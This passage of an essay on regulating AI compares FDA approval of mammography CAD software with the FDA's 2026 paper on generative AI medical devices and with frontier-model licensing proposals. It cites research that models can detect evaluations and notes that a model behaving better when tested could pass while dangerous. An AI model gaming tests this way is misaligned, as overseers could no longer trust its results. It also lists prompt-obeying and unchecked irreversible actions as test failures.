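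Errors are also harder to count in a report than in a set of marks. One run of the software might produce "possible small nodule" and another "no definite nodule", and a tester has to decide whether these are the same answer. Rare findings require large samples. A tester needs about 50 cases of a finding to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, so if the finding appears on one X-ray in 2,000, a random sample would need about 100,000 X-rays. Makers can search archives for rare cases instead, but the test then resembles ordinary practice less, as it did in CAD's reader studies.

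### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper is not guidance, and on its page for the paper the FDA leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA thinks tests developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. A tester can run every film in a collection through ImageChecker but cannot try every question a patient might type into a generative AI device. Similarly, medical schools cannot examine students on every case they will meet. The FDA therefore suggests assessing a device's competency much as examiners assess a clinician's, with standard tests, observed practice and later reassessment.

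It would first place each function on a grid with two axes. One is how independently the software acts, ranging from giving information, to directing the user, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk of a device that in effect directs the patient.

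A function's risk also depends on who uses it. The same output may be riskier for a patient than for a doctor, or for a generalist than for a specialist, according to the law firm WSGR. A measurement can carry significant risk if users cannot check it. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can turn into instructions.

The tests before sale would start with benchmarks, which are reusable sets of test questions or cases. Innolitics lists ten elements, which fall into four groups:

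| Group | Elements | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | Sending too few or too many people to hospital, obeying prompts that pull the device outside its task |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early, ignoring kidney function when setting a dose |
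| Generalisability | Consistency, performance across groups of patients | Giving different answers to a reworded question, doing worse with some dialects |
| Agentic devices only | Planning and using tools | Overlooking a tool's error, taking an irreversible step without a human check |

Device makers would choose their methods and pass marks in advance, and graders would be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA would accept a language model as a grader on the same terms. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, welcomes this and suggests having people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports, then using those grades to train a model to grade the rest.

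The grader's errors could make the measured error rate much too high. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 reports contain a serious error, and that the grader correctly judges 95% of the bad reports and 95% of the good ones. It flags 190 of the 200 bad reports but also 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so the measured error rate is 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. A maker can correct for this if it knows how often the grader is wrong, but the 1,000 reports that people graded would include only about 20 bad ones to check it against.

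The FDA calls the stage after benchmarking clinical confirmation and describes five approaches to it, in order of increasing rigour: tests on past patients' data, running the device in a clinic while hiding its output from staff, sessions with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. For questions with several acceptable answers, it might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical practising clinician. It also raises the possibility of testing the clinician and the device together, an approach supported by the history of CAD.

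### Less evidence before sale, more after

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if makers monitor their devices more closely after sale. A maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each change, have independent clinicians grade samples of real outputs, or watch for drift in the inputs and the model. Innolitics supports this approach, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of a device on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

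CAD's record only partly supports that argument. Premarket studies did miss how radiologists would behave after a year of false marks, but the FDA's public record of R2's required post-approval study contains no results. The exchange would protect patients only if the maker had to finish the monitoring by a deadline and stop selling a device that failed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that existing FDA guidance already allows some evidence of effectiveness to wait until after sale, but that the agency has been reluctant to use the option.

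Clinicians may be able to grade a chatbot's answer within minutes, whereas a missed cancer takes a year or more to appear. But a sample of answers can miss rare errors. If a clinician finds no serious error in 300 randomly chosen answers, the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean thousands of serious errors a year for a device that gives a million answers annually.

Many devices will run on a model that another company owns and can change. R2 controlled its own code, but a company that builds a device on someone else's model may not know when the model changes. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could solve this. It also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's training data and known failures, and commit to announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file with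 the developer's permission, but would still have to test their own products. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not yet explained which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS's *GenAI* reported on the responses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria, because two makers could place similar devices differently on them. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt makers to design around them, and it proposes testing specific tasks instead of general "competency." This is close to how the FDA reviewed CAD, and it suits a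 device with a short list of tasks better than one that answers open questions.

Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for the verification and validation that every device maker already does. She mainly objects that pass marks should follow from a written specification of what the device must do, and the FDA has not discussed how to write one for software whose outputs vary. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want makers to be responsible for safety and performance. In the United States, the states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt that the FDA's powers extend to devices that can do a doctor's work.

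After an FDA meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing legal powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### The case for approving general-purpose models

The FDA would evaluate the finished medical device, not the general-purpose model underneath it. Some researchers want a government to review the most capable models themselves before release, whatever people use them for. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation, in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and needs a licence that depends on the results. Premarket approval of a class III device fits that definition.

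In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's oversight of high-risk devices to recommend approval gates for foundation models. Developers would have to prove at these gates that a model is safe, and scrutiny would continue after release. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American research body, emphasised the information that approval generates. Because companies must produce evidence before they can sell, the public and other regulators learn things that the companies might never have measured.

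Supporters of an approval model can cite CAD as evidence that testing before approval can reveal problems early. To win approval, MammoReader's maker tested how often patients were recalled and found an increase similar to the one Fenton's team reported from clinics five years later. Supporters can also argue that a product's spread is hard to reverse. Radiologists still used CAD on most of Medicare's screening mammograms the year after Fenton's results appeared, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take back the copies.

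When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, it cited problems with CAD makers' performance tests. Those problems also support the case for reviewing general-purpose models before release. Developers' own tests of these models might have similar faults, and without such a review nobody outside would be obliged to look for them.

### The case against

Carpenter and Ezell found several problems with applying an approval model to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The product is hard to define because a developer can release one model with many sets of instructions and tools. Nobody can list the possible harms with much confidence, let alone estimate their probability. Harm can spread to people who never used the model, and several companies may share responsibility for it. By contrast, a false mark from ImageChecker affected one woman at one clinic and came from one company's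 program.

The lack of an intended use also makes it hard to weigh the benefits and risks of general-purpose AI. The FDA approves a device if its probable benefits outweigh its risks in a stated group of patients, but a chatbot's users include programmers, schoolchildren and people looking for medical advice. A regulator could instead set a limit on danger, for example by blocking the release of a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons.

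Danger tests of this kind would restore an outcome that can be counted, such as the number of steps of a simulated attack a model completes. Supporters could add that CAD's simplest measurements, such as the share of cancers it marked, held up in clinics. But ImageChecker processed test films and patients' films the same way, while a language model may be able to tell when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model distinguished test conversations from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous in use. Users may also find abilities that testers missed, by adding tools or wording their requests differently.

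Licensing could also strengthen the companies that already lead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) oppose restricting who may build powerful AI, because concentrating it in a few companies reduces competition and creates single points of failure. They prefer making society more resilient to misuse and accidents. R2's history only partly supports their argument. The company stood to gain from a costly route to market, but two rivals soon won approval.

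Opponents of an approval model can also cite CAD's results in practice. The FDA approved ImageChecker on a projected benefit that researchers later struggled to find, so approval may reassure buyers more than the evidence justifies. Supporters could reply that the FDA should require better evidence before approval, but nobody could have collected the missing evidence before the device was sold.

### Proposals in late 2026

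Some AI companies now want rules that cover development as well as sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

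If the government had the power to block training, a developer could presumably go ahead unless the government stepped in, whereas a class III device stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The closest parallel in the FDA's rules is the 30-day notice for new manufacturing methods, which a maker may introduce if the agency does not object in time. Amodei's suggested wait is a little shorter than the average of 100 days for R2's two algorithm reviews.

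The European Union's AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models either. It requires the developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. R2's claims changed with the choice of denominator for the same films, and a developer trying to stay under a limit would likewise have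 an obvious reason to argue about the measure.
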